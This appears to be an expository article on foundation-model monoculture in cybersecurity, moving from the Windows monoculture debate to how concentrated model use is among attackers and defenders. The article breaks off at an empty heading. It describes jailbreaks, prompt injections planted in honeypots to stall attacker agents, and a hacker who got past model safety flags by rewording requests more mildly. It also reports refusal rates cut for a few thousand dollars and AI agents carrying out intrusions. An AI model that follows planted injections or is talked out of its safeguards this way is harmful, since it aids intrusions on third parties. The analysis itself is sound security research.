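# Foundation model monoculture as a security weakness for attackers and defenders

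## The monoculture argument, from operating systems to AI models

Foundation model monoculture is the dependence of many AI systems on the same few large models, or on models so alike that they share weaknesses. A foundation model, or base model, is a large model trained on broad data that developers use to build many other systems. This dependence matters for computer security because intruders now use such models to break into computers, and security teams use them to keep intruders out. If systems built on one base model fail on the same inputs, anyone who finds one such input can use it against many of them. Security researchers made this argument about operating systems long before anyone applied it to AI, and their critics raised most of the objections that can be raised against the AI version.

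### The 2003 report

In September 2003, seven security specialists warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance of the desktop had itself become a security problem (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). The report cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Its lead author, Daniel Geer, was chief technology officer of the consulting firm @stake. His co-authors included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Rebecca Bace, who had led early research on intrusion detection at the National Security Agency. The publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had an interest in the matter. Its members included AOL, Oracle and Sun, and it had taken part in the antitrust suits against Microsoft (Ward, 2003, *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*).

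Geer and colleagues start from two kinds of attack that could hurt a whole society. The first hits a target that nothing can replace, such as an air traffic control computer, and a society can protect such targets by concentrating people and money on them. The second cascades from machine to machine until it has reached most of them. The worms Nimda and Slammer spread this way among Windows computers, which were so alike that a worm that worked on one would probably work on the next. Redundancy, which means keeping spares, works well against random faults because the spare is unlikely to break at the same moment, but it does nothing against a cascade because the spare has the same flaw. Stopping a cascade requires machines of a different kind.

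The second argument was that Microsoft's products had unusually many flaws. Geer and colleagues assumed that complexity grows with the square of code size and that Microsoft's code was four to six times as large as its competitors', and estimated that it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This argument concerns one company's engineering and would not apply to a monopolist that wrote better code. Udell, in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed with a writer at The Register who had made roughly this point, that a monoculture with a sound basic design need not suffer cascades at all. The first argument still holds as long as sound designs have some flaws. Perry Metzger, another of the seven, told reporters that the problem would be the same if every machine on earth ran Mac OS X.

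The seven proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the machines in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted governments to make Microsoft publish its interface specifications and offer Office on rival systems, so that customers could switch. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would only produce two monopolies.

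The day after publication, @stake, which did consulting work for Microsoft, announced that Geer no longer worked there. HeraldNet's *Critic of Microsoft software loses his job* (2003) included the firm's statement that it had not sanctioned Geer's part in the report, and denials from both companies that Microsoft was involved in the decision. An unnamed @stake official explained the departure to Computerworld by saying that a corporate officer should have known Microsoft was a client, according to a passage a reader posted to the Full Disclosure mailing list. In the same article, @stake's research director accepted the basic premise that diversity is safer. Geer doubted the official account. According to Fisher's *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (2003), the firm dated the departure to Tuesday, but Geer had introduced himself to reporters as its employee on Wednesday.

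### Forrest's precedent and Geer's arithmetic

The idea was older than the report, and Geer credited it to Stephanie Forrest. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) compared computers with living populations, in which genetic variety helps keep one disease from spreading to everyone. Manufacturers make millions of copies of a single design, so an attack script that works on one machine will probably work on thousands of others. If attackers had to craft every intrusion for a particular machine, they would need far more effort, and only valuable targets would be worth attacking.

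Forrest and colleagues proposed randomizing only details that well-behaved programs do not depend on, so that users would notice no difference between machines. They tested the idea on the buffer overflow, an attack in which oversized input spills into neighboring memory and redirects the program. Because this attack relies on exact distances in memory, they altered a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, to pad larger memory allocations by a random 8 to 64 bytes. A known attack on a Linux printing program then stopped working. The change had a negligible effect on processor time and used perhaps 10 to 15 percent more of one area of memory.

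In *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (December 2005), Geer estimated the risk to a single organization. He assumed that it has *y* machines, that each has a probability *x* of catching an infection from outside, and that one infected machine infects all the others. The probability that no machine is infected is (1 − *x*)^*y*, so the chance of losing them all is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*, which reaches one half when *x* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*y*). That is a risk per machine of about 1 in 7,200 for an organization with 5,000 machines, and about 1 in 144,000 for one with 100,000. Geer took the web to have 25 million sites. If each of the smaller firm's 5,000 employees visited one at random, about 3,400 infected sites would be enough for an even chance of losing every machine, compared with 175 for the larger firm.

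The formula represents uniformity by assuming that one infection spreads to every other machine, and it has no term for the operating system. Geer did not work out the mixed case, but if the 5,000 machines were split evenly between two systems with no flaw in common, the chance of some infection would stay at 50 percent, while the chance of losing every machine would fall to about 9 percent. In this model, diversity reduces the losses but not the number of infections. A later essay by Geer, ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security*, describes the same pattern in honeybees. Colonies whose queen had mated with many males caught disease as often as other colonies, but more of their workers survived.

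Geer's 2005 article miscalculates the share of desktops under someone else's control. It puts the share at perhaps 15 percent, based on an estimate of 30,000 PCs captured a day and assumptions of 100 days until repair and 200 million PCs in the world. Those inputs give 3 million machines, or 1.5 percent, but the article's calculation uses ten times the daily estimate. The article also cites simulations by Sean Gorman of George Mason University, in which the danger rose sharply once a single platform reached 43 percent of the communicating machines. If that threshold is right, the 50 percent cap of 2003 was too high.

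### What the critics said

Systems that run the same software share its flaws, but one patch can also protect them all. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) argued that patching and careful configuration could limit the rare mass failure, and that staff on a mixed network had two sets of vulnerabilities to watch. Geer and colleagues had anticipated the point about patching. They wrote that Slammer could still spread six months after its patch was released because ordinary users did not install patches and operators of critical systems did not dare to. This objection to the monoculture argument therefore holds to the extent that someone can update all the systems quickly.

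Schneier, one of the seven, had moved some way toward the critics by the end of the decade. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still thought monoculture dangerous but found three flaws in the argument against it. First, computers that run the same software differ in their firewalls, patches and settings, which is why the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity costs money and requires expertise, and one system locked down by experts is safer than two run by people who know each of them less well. Third, two systems provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties in the Andes, and may even make a network less secure, since an attacker can enter through whichever is weaker.

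Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist, took this last point further in a debate with Geer, which Fisher (2004) covered in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*. Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1 percent of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic still slowed the network. Charney said the world would need millions of operating systems to prevent that through diversity. This is an argument against the 50 percent cap, but it also means that a shared flaw can do wide damage long before it reaches most machines.

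A column in Communications of the ACM argued that diversity helps only if a second system can take over from the first, does not fail because the first has failed, has a fundamentally different design, and can work together with the first. The column expressed doubt that computer systems met these conditions. Rival operating systems had copied from each other, and even programmers who work separately tend to miss the same problems, so their programs fail on the same inputs. Of all the objections, this one is the most directly relevant to AI models trained by different companies.

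Microsoft meanwhile adopted Forrest's idea. In March 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would randomize the positions of key data in memory, which gives diversity within one product. Geer spoke of "total vindication" in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Windows still held 97 percent of its market, and the security managers eWeek interviewed said running several systems cost too much. eWeek's *Beware the Windows Monoculture* conceded that the report's predicted "massive, cascading failures" had not happened as such.

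Much of the disagreement about monoculture arises because people have different attacks in mind. In October 2007 a workshop of experts met at the request of the US Air Force, which was about to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), written with Ken Birman, a colleague at Cornell University, reports the findings and sorts attacks by who introduces the weakness. A configuration attack exploits a mistake an administrator or user made when setting up a machine. Monoculture helps defenders here, because experts can prepare one configuration with great care and lock it. A technology attack exploits an error the software's maker left in the product, and monoculture makes it worse because every machine has the error. A trust attack exploits the trust that machines on a network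 place in one another. Diversity helps this attacker, who can break into the weakest kind of machine and use it to reach the rest.

Workshop participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common, though they had no data on this, and expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easy openings were gone. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) therefore concludes that a monoculture combined with automated diversity, such as memory layout randomization, is a sensible defense. The participants also noted that randomization works only with some probability and tends to turn a break-in into a crash, which is a problem for systems that must stay up. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues) proposes running several randomized variants of a program side by side on the same inputs and watching for differences, so that an attacker would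 have to compromise all of them with one input.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A monoculture can fail without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective update to Windows computers running its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for intrusions. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the company's checking software let the file through at 04:09 UTC. The sensor tried to read memory outside its bounds, could not handle the resulting error, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Many had to be repaired by hand, one at a time, as TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explained. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent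 of the sensors were back online by July 29.

Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2024). The failure still grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut people off from health care and banking, because the organizations that run such services tend to be CrowdStrike customers. Charney's remark about Slammer applies here too, because the share of machines affected is a poor measure of harm when those machines run critical services.

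Two details carry over to AI. Customers could already choose to stay one or two versions behind on the sensor, but that setting did not cover the rapid updates, so customers who had chosen an older version received the bad file with everyone else. To fix this, CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over when they arrive. Staging creates temporary diversity because customers run different versions during the rollout.

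### From operating systems to base models

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) coined the term "foundation model" and raised the monoculture concern under the name "homogenization." It describes AI as becoming more uniform over time. Machine learning let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning let them share a network design, and now they share the model itself. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT and T5. Both improvements and defects in a base model reach every system built on it. In the worst case the paper describes, a base model is built into several critical functions at once, which could produce "correlated failures that span multiple critical functions or failsafes." Correlated failure means that systems fail on the same inputs more often than they would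 if their failures were independent. Failsafes are relevant to security because one model may well check the work of another. In 2021 this risk was a forecast with little measurement behind it.

Base models are either open-weight or hosted. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its maker has released its trained parameters, or weights. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor users and cut them off. Fine-tuning a base model means training it further, usually for a narrower purpose, and produces a derivative model. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or command line, and its harness is the software that connects it to those tools. An AI attacker is an agent that carries out steps of a cyberattack for a person or group. An AI defense is a security tool that relies on a model, for instance to recognize malware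 or sort alerts by urgency.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections play the role in the debate over language models that buffer overflows played in the older debate over operating systems. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is text, placed in material a model reads such as a web page or log file, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists jailbreaks as a danger to every type of model it covers and prompt injection as a danger to language models.

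Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why popular software suffers more infections: it is a more attractive target, and a worm that tries a random machine is more likely to find a victim. The first reason applies unchanged to models, but the second does not, at least not directly, because a jailbreak does not ordinarily copy itself from one model to the next and somebody has to deliver it. A monoculture lets that person reuse the same work against many targets.

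The best technical remedy from the older debate is also hard to apply to AI models. Forrest and colleagues could scramble the layout of memory because legitimate programs do not depend on it. Prompt injections work mostly through the meaning of text, which legitimate users also depend on. The Air Force workshop met the same difficulty with web standards and concluded that diversity could not, at the time, defend against attacks that exploit the semantics of a shared interface.

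### Three kinds of sharing

Two AI systems can share a provider, share weights, or behave alike even though different developers trained them. These cases are worth separating because they lead to different failures, which different people can repair.

| Pair of systems | Same provider | Same weights | Similar behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two customers of one hosted model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two derivatives of one base model | Sometimes | In part | Usually |
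| Two separately trained models | No | No | Perhaps |
| One model in two harnesses | Sometimes | Yes | In the model, less so in the whole system |

Customers of the same hosted model share a point of failure, as CrowdStrike's customers do. An outage, a bad update or a policy change at the provider affects all of them at once, whether or not an attacker is involved. An input that fools the model for one customer will very likely fool it for the others. Sharing a model also has the benefit that defenders of monoculture have always claimed. If the provider sees an attack on one customer, it can repair the model for all of them. This benefit is stronger than it was for Windows users because customers don't have to install anything.

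Two derivatives of one open-weight model start from the same weights, which fine-tuning changes but does not replace. Inheritance is the extent to which the base model's weaknesses persist in its derivatives. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate that such vulnerabilities pass from foundation models to systems built on them, so an attacker can use the public base as a starting point for attacking its derivatives. The derivatives may have no provider to maintain them, in which case each owner has to find and repair the weakness alone. Owners of systems vulnerable to Slammer also had to make repairs individually, but here there may be no patch to apply.

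The first two kinds of sharing don't apply to separately trained models, which can be alike only in how they behave. They may behave alike because developers train on overlapping data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that systems trained on shared data appeared more prone to fail the same individuals. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can also make models behave alike. Transfer, when an attack developed on one model also works on another, shows how similarly the models respond to that attack.

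In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) estimated how many different attacks it takes to compromise every model in a group. For eight models from five developers, the average was 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after they fine-tuned all eight on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. For a less varied group of six, five of them from the Qwen family, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. Some of the decline may reflect weaker individual models. In a third group, of ten small models, however, the number of attacks needed to break 85 percent of the group fell by 15.0 percent, while the robustness of the individual models fell by 5.3 percent. Models built by separate companies can therefore become more alike in their weaknesses through later training, and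 a buyer who compares brand names would not notice.

The last pair, one model in two harnesses, illustrates Schneier's point that computers with the same software still differ. A prompt injection that gets the model to try to delete files does no harm if the harness doesn't let it delete them. One harness may filter what the model reads, and another may require a person's approval before the model acts. The workshop's three classes of attack fit this case quite well. A careless grant of permissions in the harness resembles a configuration error, a jailbreak exploits something closer to a flaw in the product, and an agent that accepts whatever another agent tells it is open to a trust attack. A count of how many products use a given model therefore overstates how many would fail together. Even quite different models, if they run in the same popular harness, share any flaw it has.

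### The argument in four premises

Put generally, the claim that monoculture is an exploitable weakness needs four things to be true.

1. Each side relies on few base models.
2. Systems built on those models fail together.
3. Someone can find such a failure without access to the target.
4. Exploiting it gains more than the other side can recover by patching, switching models or adding checks.

The Windows debate was mostly about the second and fourth premises. Nobody disputed the first, and the third was obvious because anyone could buy a copy of Windows and experiment at home. For AI, none of the four is obvious. Attackers can experiment on an open-weight model as privately as on a copy of Windows, but the provider of a hosted model may notice a customer who spends weeks looking for ways to break it. Attackers could avoid the provider's attention by searching on a similar open-weight model,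 but the argument would then also require the attack to transfer to the hosted one. All four premises also have to hold for the same systems, so even plenty of evidence for shared failures among small research models would not settle much about the products that security teams buy.

One version of the argument concerns attackers who exploit AI defenses. Suppose several malware scanners use derivatives of one open-weight model. An attacker can study the base model in private, and an evasion that works on it may work on every scanner at once, before any vendor notices. The vendors can retrain, move to another base model, or add a check that uses no model. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how quickly they can do this, how much it costs, and how many false alarms it causes. Whether a mixture of models would have protected them is a separate question.

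Defenders can also exploit AI attackers that share a model. If several criminal groups run their agents on the same model, a defender can run it too, look for text that makes it stop or waste time, and place that text where an intruder is likely to read it. The text could go in a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate use that defenders set up to attract and observe intruders. Fingerprinting, which means inferring from an agent's traces which model or harness it uses, would help the defender choose suitable text. The groups can respond by switching models or by having the harness filter what the model reads.

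Attackers and defenders can also use the same model to search for flaws in ordinary software, rather than in AI systems. If this leads them to find the same flaws, an attacker may be unable to keep one secret for later use, and a defender who finds one first has reason to patch it quickly. Security researchers use the term "rediscovery" for two or more parties independently finding the same flaw.

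Monoculture affects attackers and defenders differently. A security vendor has to consider its customers and release schedule before changing models, while a criminal group can switch overnight if another model is good enough. But if the group uses a hosted model, the provider can close its account. The group can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model, but then the provider can't push patches to its copy, so any weakness that defenders find will remain until the group replaces the model or works around the problem.

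## How concentrated the use of base models is

The monoculture argument holds only if attackers and defenders each rely on a few base models, and whether they do depends partly on how concentration is measured. The simplest measure is market share, the fraction of all use that goes to one model. A single share doesn't show how the rest of the market is divided, so economists also use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. If four models have 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.1² = 0.345. It would be 0.25 if the four models had equal shares and 1 if one model had the whole market.

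The index is also the probability that two users picked at random rely on the same model. In the example, an attacker who has broken one system and picks another at random has about a one in three chance of finding the same model. The index doesn't account for attacks that transfer between models, which raise the danger, or for differences between harnesses, which lower it.

Counting products, model operators or base models can give very different measures of concentration. Suppose ten security products each have 10% of the market. Six of the vendors run the same open-weight model on their own servers, and the other four buy access to one hosted model. By product, the concentration index (the sum of squared market shares) is 0.10. By operator, it is 0.22, because the hosted model's provider has 40% of the market. By base model, it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The operator measure is more useful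 for assessing the risk of outages, and the base-model measure for assessing the risk of a shared jailbreak.

Outsiders often can't do the last count. In 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and said it performed about as well as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. The company later disclosed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Until then, anyone listing products would have counted Composer 2 and Kimi as rivals.

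### Downloads, derivatives and traffic

Most public data come from Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open-weight models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models there between June 2020 and August 2025. In 2021 the Herfindahl index was about 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. (The paper lists these two values in the opposite order, which is inconsistent with its figure of over 60 percent of downloads for the United States, since that share alone adds at least 0.36 to the country index.) Concentration fell after the image generator Stable Diffusion led thousands of hobbyists to adapt models. It began to rise again in 2025, as more downloads went to two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

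Estimates of Qwen's share of downloads depend heavily on the method. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking, it had 4.6 percent of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, credit it with 942 million of 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, or 46 percent. Both used Hugging Face's data, but Longpre and colleagues included image, speech and video models and counted one download per user per day, while Lambert and Brand included only language models and counted every request for a file. Longpre and colleagues' ranking also credits downloads to whoever uploaded the file, so its top developer, with 16.4 percent, is a group that repackages other people's models to run on ordinary computers. Some of their other analyses credit downloads to the original base model, which is better for studying inherited weaknesses.

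Neither figure measures how many systems are in use. A company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers with it adds one download, while a testing script that downloads a small model every hour can add thousands. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but find the same trends in other measures of use.

Counting a base model's derivatives comes closer to measuring how many models could inherit its weaknesses. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. The maps depend on labels that uploaders supply, and a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's. The study also found that models in the same family tend to have similar labels for traits such as license, language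 and task, but this is not evidence that they share weaknesses.

According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen's share of new derivative language models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, when Meta's Llama had 11 percent. Those two shares alone contribute 0.49 to the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares. Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5 that month may have inflated Qwen's share. From May 2025 on, Qwen had 40 percent or more, and a 40 percent share adds only 0.16 to the index. The leader also changes. The French company Mistral had 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023, and Llama had 44 percent in August 2024, so products already in service may well descend from a base that developers no longer choose.

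| Measure | Leader | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of open language models, to March 2026 | Qwen | 46% |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | Qwen | 69% |
| Downloads of models under 10 billion parameters | Qwen | 44% |
| Downloads of models over 250 billion parameters | DeepSeek | 47% |
| Open-model traffic on OpenRouter, June 2025 | DeepSeek | 76% |
| Open-model traffic on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek | 31% |

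The figures in the table come from Lambert and Brand, except the first, which is calculated from their totals. OpenRouter passes its users' requests on to many different models and measures traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Shares in this kind of market can change quickly. Llama went from 37 percent of OpenRouter's open-model traffic in January 2025 to zero by August, and a model that the phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27 percent a month later. Qwen's lead in downloads comes mostly from small models. An agent carrying out an attack with many steps needs a more capable model, so the lower half of the table is probably the better guide to what attackers use.

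This describes only open-weight models. Hosted models averaged about 70 percent of OpenRouter's total traffic, according to *State of AI* (2026), although Chinese open-weight models reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter a poor sample because its traffic is skewed toward models that people can't easily get elsewhere. If so, hosted models probably have an even larger share of overall use.

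Researchers also rely on Qwen. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Qwen made up nearly half of the open-weight choices among scientific papers that used a single model family. Qwen also appeared in 62 percent of the 2026 papers that compared several families. If security research follows the same pattern, the field will know much more about Qwen's weaknesses than about those of less-studied models.

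### American companies on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. During a seven-month investigation, the committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads on the leading repository, according to the report as described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

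Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on US servers. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it told investigators it could replace most of them almost immediately but might need six months for one. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) pointed out.

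The chairmen present this as dependence, and they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The evidence for the monoculture argument is more mixed. A company that runs 25 model families is less exposed to a flaw in any one of them than a company that runs a single American model, unless the 25 share the flaw. The committees also picked the three companies as examples rather than sampling them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes 12 recommendations, of which the most useful for measuring concentration is an "AI bill of materials." It would show buyers which models are inside a product, which they could not see with Composer 2.

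### The models attackers use

The most detailed public case comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai sent orders over Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source harness running DeepSeek. The team could watch closely because the agent, when asked to start a file server, mistakenly started one in the hacker's home directory. This exposed settings, target lists and session logs on the open internet.

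In a session on May 7, 2026, the agent seems to have worked from a single instruction. It looked for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent then surveyed ten other product families and chose n8n, a workflow tool with about 647,000 installations visible worldwide and 25,000 in China. It sampled around 100 of the Chinese installations, checked the versions of about 40 and found three that were vulnerable. The attack needed an upload form that worked without a login, and none of the three had one. The log ends after a scan of more than 50 others, which also found no such form.

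The hacker did better by hand, using ordinary scripts and exploiting other flaws to steal data from three organizations and run commands on 11 servers belonging to others. Unit 42 counted over 460 attempted targets for the manual and autonomous work together. It confirmed no break-in by the agent acting alone, but thought the margin was narrow, since ordinary security settings had stopped both attempts. The manual and autonomous attacks targeted different software, so comparing their results is not a clean test of human against machine. The manual work may also have involved AI. Unit 42 found signs that the hacker had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the folders where exploits were being developed, but no chat logs survived. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), which dates Unit 42's publication to July 30, reports that the hacker used neither Codex nor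 Anthropic's Claude Code for attacks, but this evidence is too weak to support that claim.

The hacker had set up seven model families: DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi, MiniMax, Claude and GPT. The hacker used Claude Code only for a few connection tests. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 infers that such controls probably pushed the hacker toward DeepSeek. Despite the range of models installed, the one autonomous attack in the logs ran on a single model. DeepSeek is an open-weight model, but the hacker used it through the company's online service instead of running a private copy, so the company could have seen the requests and cut them off.

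Other reports also describe attackers using DeepSeek. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine tasks to AI and using it to write malware, though the timing does not prove that AI caused the increase. OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* lists DeepSeek and Kimi K3 among the models the groups mainly used, but adds that TeamT5 could not always identify the model. The House chairmen also cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks in the fall of 2026 with a Chinese open-source tool running a DeepSeek model.

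American models appear just as prominently in other cases. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that ran on Claude Code. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the group connected Claude Code to open-source intrusion tools and had it carry out reconnaissance, break into systems, move through networks and steal data, making decisions as it went. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, far more than Unit 42's hacker achieved with an autonomous agent. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) summarizes OALABS research on another hacker, who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies and presented the work as authorized testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got around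 each flag with milder wording.

Even the "custom" models that criminals sell may not add to the variety of base models in use. Google's threat researchers examined a dark-web toolkit advertised as purpose-built for attacks and found that it ran on open-source tools and public models, including Gemini. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* explains that criminals steal access keys from legitimate customers to power such services. A count of criminal products would include the toolkit as a separate model, although a change in Gemini's safeguards could affect it and every other service that resells Gemini.

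These cases can't be added up into market shares, because the way each investigator came across the attackers largely determined which models turned up.

| Investigator | Models identified | Source of the identification | Attackers likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Guru and colleagues) | Claude | Its own account records | Users of any other model |
| Google (ITPro) | Mostly Gemini | Largely activity on its own service | Users of most other models |
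| Unit 42 | DeepSeek, six others set up | Files the agent exposed | Careful operators |
| OALABS (Uren) | Claude, GPT | A copy of the hacker's working directory | Careful operators |
| TeamT5 (OODA Loop) | DeepSeek, Kimi | Investigation of Chinese groups | Groups elsewhere |

Guru and colleagues analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. All of them used Claude, so the sample's Herfindahl index is 1 regardless of which models attackers in general use. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware that isn't open to strangers would appear in neither a provider's records nor a leaked directory. Fingerprinting may help investigators on the victim's side identify the model, but TeamT5 found that this isn't always possible. The published cases therefore probably understate the use of open-weight models, by an unknown amount.

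### How far open-weight models trail

Attackers' choice of models depends on how good the freely available ones are. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

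The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The upper end comes from simulated networks. In one, an intruder must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives these simulations less weight because it has fewer of them. They also contain no active defenders, so they are better for comparing models than for judging what any of them could do to a well-guarded company.

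Safeguards hardly hindered AISI, which asked again when V4-Pro sometimes refused a task. The open models also cost less. At list prices, a full-length run on the network simulations cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

AISI cautioned that its estimate might not hold after April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. According to the House report, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's latest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. That is a lag of about five months, in the middle of AISI's range, though the report concerns one skill and comes from a competitor. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen also say that about $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between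 3 and 6 percent.

An attacker who wants near-frontier ability without being monitored by a provider therefore has only a few model families to choose from at any time, chiefly GLM, DeepSeek and perhaps Kimi. The choice is much wider for routine break-ins. Uren argues that the hacker in the OALABS case could now get the same results from Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. If that is right, ambitious attackers are more likely than ordinary attackers to share a base model, but the model they share may change every few months.

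### Defenders, and the overlap

Much less is public about defenders. There seems to be no count of which base models the major security products use, so nobody outside the industry can calculate market shares or a Herfindahl index for them. Unit 42's report is typical. It names the models behind the hacker's tools but no base model for any of the Palo Alto Networks products it recommends against such attacks, and some of those products may not use a language model at all. Concentration among AI defenses is plausible because so few companies train leading models, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the wider market.

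Restricted-access programs are easier to trace to a provider, because each belongs to a single developer. Anthropic blocks some requests on its most capable models. It sends others, which attackers and defenders might both make, through its Cyber Verification Program so that vetted defenders can keep using Claude for them. Under Project Glasswing, it studies the offensive abilities of its strongest model before wider release. OpenAI announced Patch the Planet in June 2026, a project with the security firm Trail of Bits to make open-source software safer. A defender who works mainly through one of these programs relies on one provider by design. The number of defenders who do so is not public.

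Vetted defenders use Claude, and so did attackers, including the espionage group, the hacker in the OALABS case and the owners of the 832 banned accounts. But the two sides don't necessarily use the same version. When Anthropic or OpenAI gives defenders early access to its strongest model, attackers may have to wait some months for an open-weight equivalent, and until then the two sides run different models. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders to prepare, and estimates that it has shrunk.

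Some attackers and their possible targets use the same families of Chinese open-weight models. Procurement records that the House committees examined include a July 2026 tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and a separate military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. IANS reports that major American companies use some of the same model families. Those companies mostly use the models for customer service and coding, not for defense, but military staff who train with such models could learn how they fail without sending a request to an American server.

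## Correlated failure and how it is measured

Market shares show how many systems depend on a model, but not whether those systems fail together. Two products built on Qwen might fail on different inputs, while products built on rival models might share failures. The second premise of the monoculture argument is that systems sharing a model tend to fail together, and researchers usually test this by measuring the correlation between systems' failures.

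### The joint failure rate

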